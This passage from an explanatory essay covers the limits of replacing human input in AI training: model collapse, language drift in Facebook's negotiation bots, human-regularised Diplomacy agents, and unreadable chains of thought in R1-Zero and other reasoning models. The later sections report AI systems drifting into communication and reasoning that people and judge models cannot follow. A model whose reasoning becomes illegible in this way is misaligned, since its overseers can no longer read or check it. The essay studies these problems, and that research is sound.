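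The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 5.2% when the larger models only chose between answers instead of writing them for the student to imitate. RLAIF may therefore pass on less of a judge's taste than training on model-written answers does.

### Training on text that models wrote

Models also write a growing share of the text online, and later models may learn from it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated this for several generations. Later models became worse at predicting the original text and sometimes wrote passages that the first model would never have produced. The researchers call this decline **model collapse**.

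Rare material disappears first. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 conversations a nurse helps a relative who doesn't want to hear any prognosis. If a model reproduces this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 conversations to train its successor, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains such a case. If none does, a successor trained only on those conversations can't learn how to handle such a case, and neither can any later model in the chain.

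In a second version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and the models became only slightly worse. They also trained these models for longer, so the original data may not explain all of the difference.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the role of the original data more directly. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training set, errors grew with every generation. Errors stayed level or fell when the researchers instead added the new stories to all the earlier data. Models trained on larger sets of purely model-written stories still got worse, so the size of the training set did not fully explain the difference.

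For a simple statistical model, they also worked out why. If each generation replaces the data, each adds the same amount of error, so after 100 generations the total is 100 times that amount. If data accumulate, the new material makes up a smaller share each time, and the error that generation *i* adds shrinks as 1/*i*². The total is then at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error, however long the process continues. If the training set grows but contains only the latest model's output, the added error shrinks as 1/*i*, and the total after 100 generations is about 5.2 and still rising.

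The two studies therefore reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about whether the original data stay in the training set. The language experiment shows that keeping the original data prevents the decline, but its original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it doesn't show that those data have to come from people.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider it unrealistic to assume that developers delete all their earlier data. They reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, which helps explain why researchers disagree about the same results. Some of these definitions require errors to grow without limit, which developers can prevent by keeping earlier data as they add new data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has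 collapsed if it is significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A series of models could stop getting worse and still count as collapsed under this definition.

Schaeffer and colleagues do take the loss of rare material seriously. In one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, a model that generated faces kept major differences such as gender when data accumulated, but no longer seemed to generate glasses. *Position* (2026), a paper on communities with little training data, argues that the danger is greatest for small languages, dialects and marginalised viewpoints, because they are already rare in the data. Even when developers keep all the human text, its share can shrink quickly. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulates this over six stages of training, as the share of real data falls from 100% to about 15%.

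Keeping old human data also doesn't replace asking people again. An archive of nurses' conversations from 2020 could preserve a rare way of breaking bad news, but it can't show whether relatives today mind hearing a prognosis from a chatbot.

### Losing human conventions

In a 2017 experiment at Facebook, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained two programs to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each program received points for the items it won, with the items valued differently for each side. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then practised against each other to win more points. When both kept learning, their language drifted away from English. The reward depended on the deal, not on whether a person could understand the messages, so either program could abandon normal English without losing points as long as the other adapted.

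Lewis and colleagues prevented this by letting only one program learn while its partner stayed fixed after being trained to imitate people. A program that drifted too far would have confused its partner and won fewer points. They also mixed in further training on the human negotiations. The paper mentions the drift only briefly and doesn't measure it, so it can't show how much each precaution helped.

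Anton Bakhtin and colleagues studied a related problem in 2022 with no-press Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory without exchanging messages. Players need allies, so a good move depends on how the others interpret it. A program that plays only itself can become stronger than any person at chess, because a sound chess strategy works whatever the opponent's habits, but in Diplomacy it may develop conventions that no human player shares.

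Bakhtin and colleagues first trained a model to imitate human players. They then trained an agent called Diplodocus by having it play itself, with a penalty for moving away from the human style, much like the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point in RLHF. They entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, where each game had one program and six people. Both versions averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games. An earlier agent, trained by self-play without human data, did much worse in the same tournament. The penalty was the main difference between these agents, though not the only one.

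The same problem may affect the reasoning that current language models write before they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format, without first being shown examples of good reasoning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, but its reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered accuracy.

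In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose studied 14 models. Many produced reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, then returned to clear language for the final answer. Claude models were an exception, so reinforcement learning need not make reasoning unreadable. When Jose made one model continue from only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%. But when the same model answered a question repeatedly, its less readable attempts were not more accurate. So it is unclear whether the unreadable text helps the model reason or is mostly a by-product of training.

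Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not encourage readable output. Developers can add a reward for readability, as DeepSeek did, but someone has to decide what counts as readable. A judge model that understood another model's private shorthand would be a poor choice, because it might approve text that people can't follow.

### Which human inputs can models replace?

The evidence that models can replace human judges is strongest for choosing between two summaries or two helpful replies. Models can also write many of the requests and answers used in training, and can set the problems when a program can check the results. In these cases, a developer can reserve human effort for the examples, the rules and the final test.

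None of these experiments tests whether a loop keeps to people's standards long after people stop contributing. Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds of self-reward, and Lee and colleagues compared models after a single course of training. Both started with models that had learned a great deal from people. A better test would run two copies of the same loop for many rounds, give only one of them fresh human labels, and then have new raters judge both. It would need to include questions on which people disagree and norms that change during the experiment, because old data and shared errors are most likely to mislead a model there.

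Some human inputs would be hard to replace even with a perfect model judge. Suppose a model could predict exactly how a representative panel of patients and relatives would vote on whether a hospital's chatbot should volunteer a prognosis. In Coyne's terms, the prediction would be excellent evidence, but it would not have the panel's authority, because nobody had voted. The hospital could use the prediction to save the panel's time on routine cases, but if it had promised to let the panel decide, it would still have to ask the panel.
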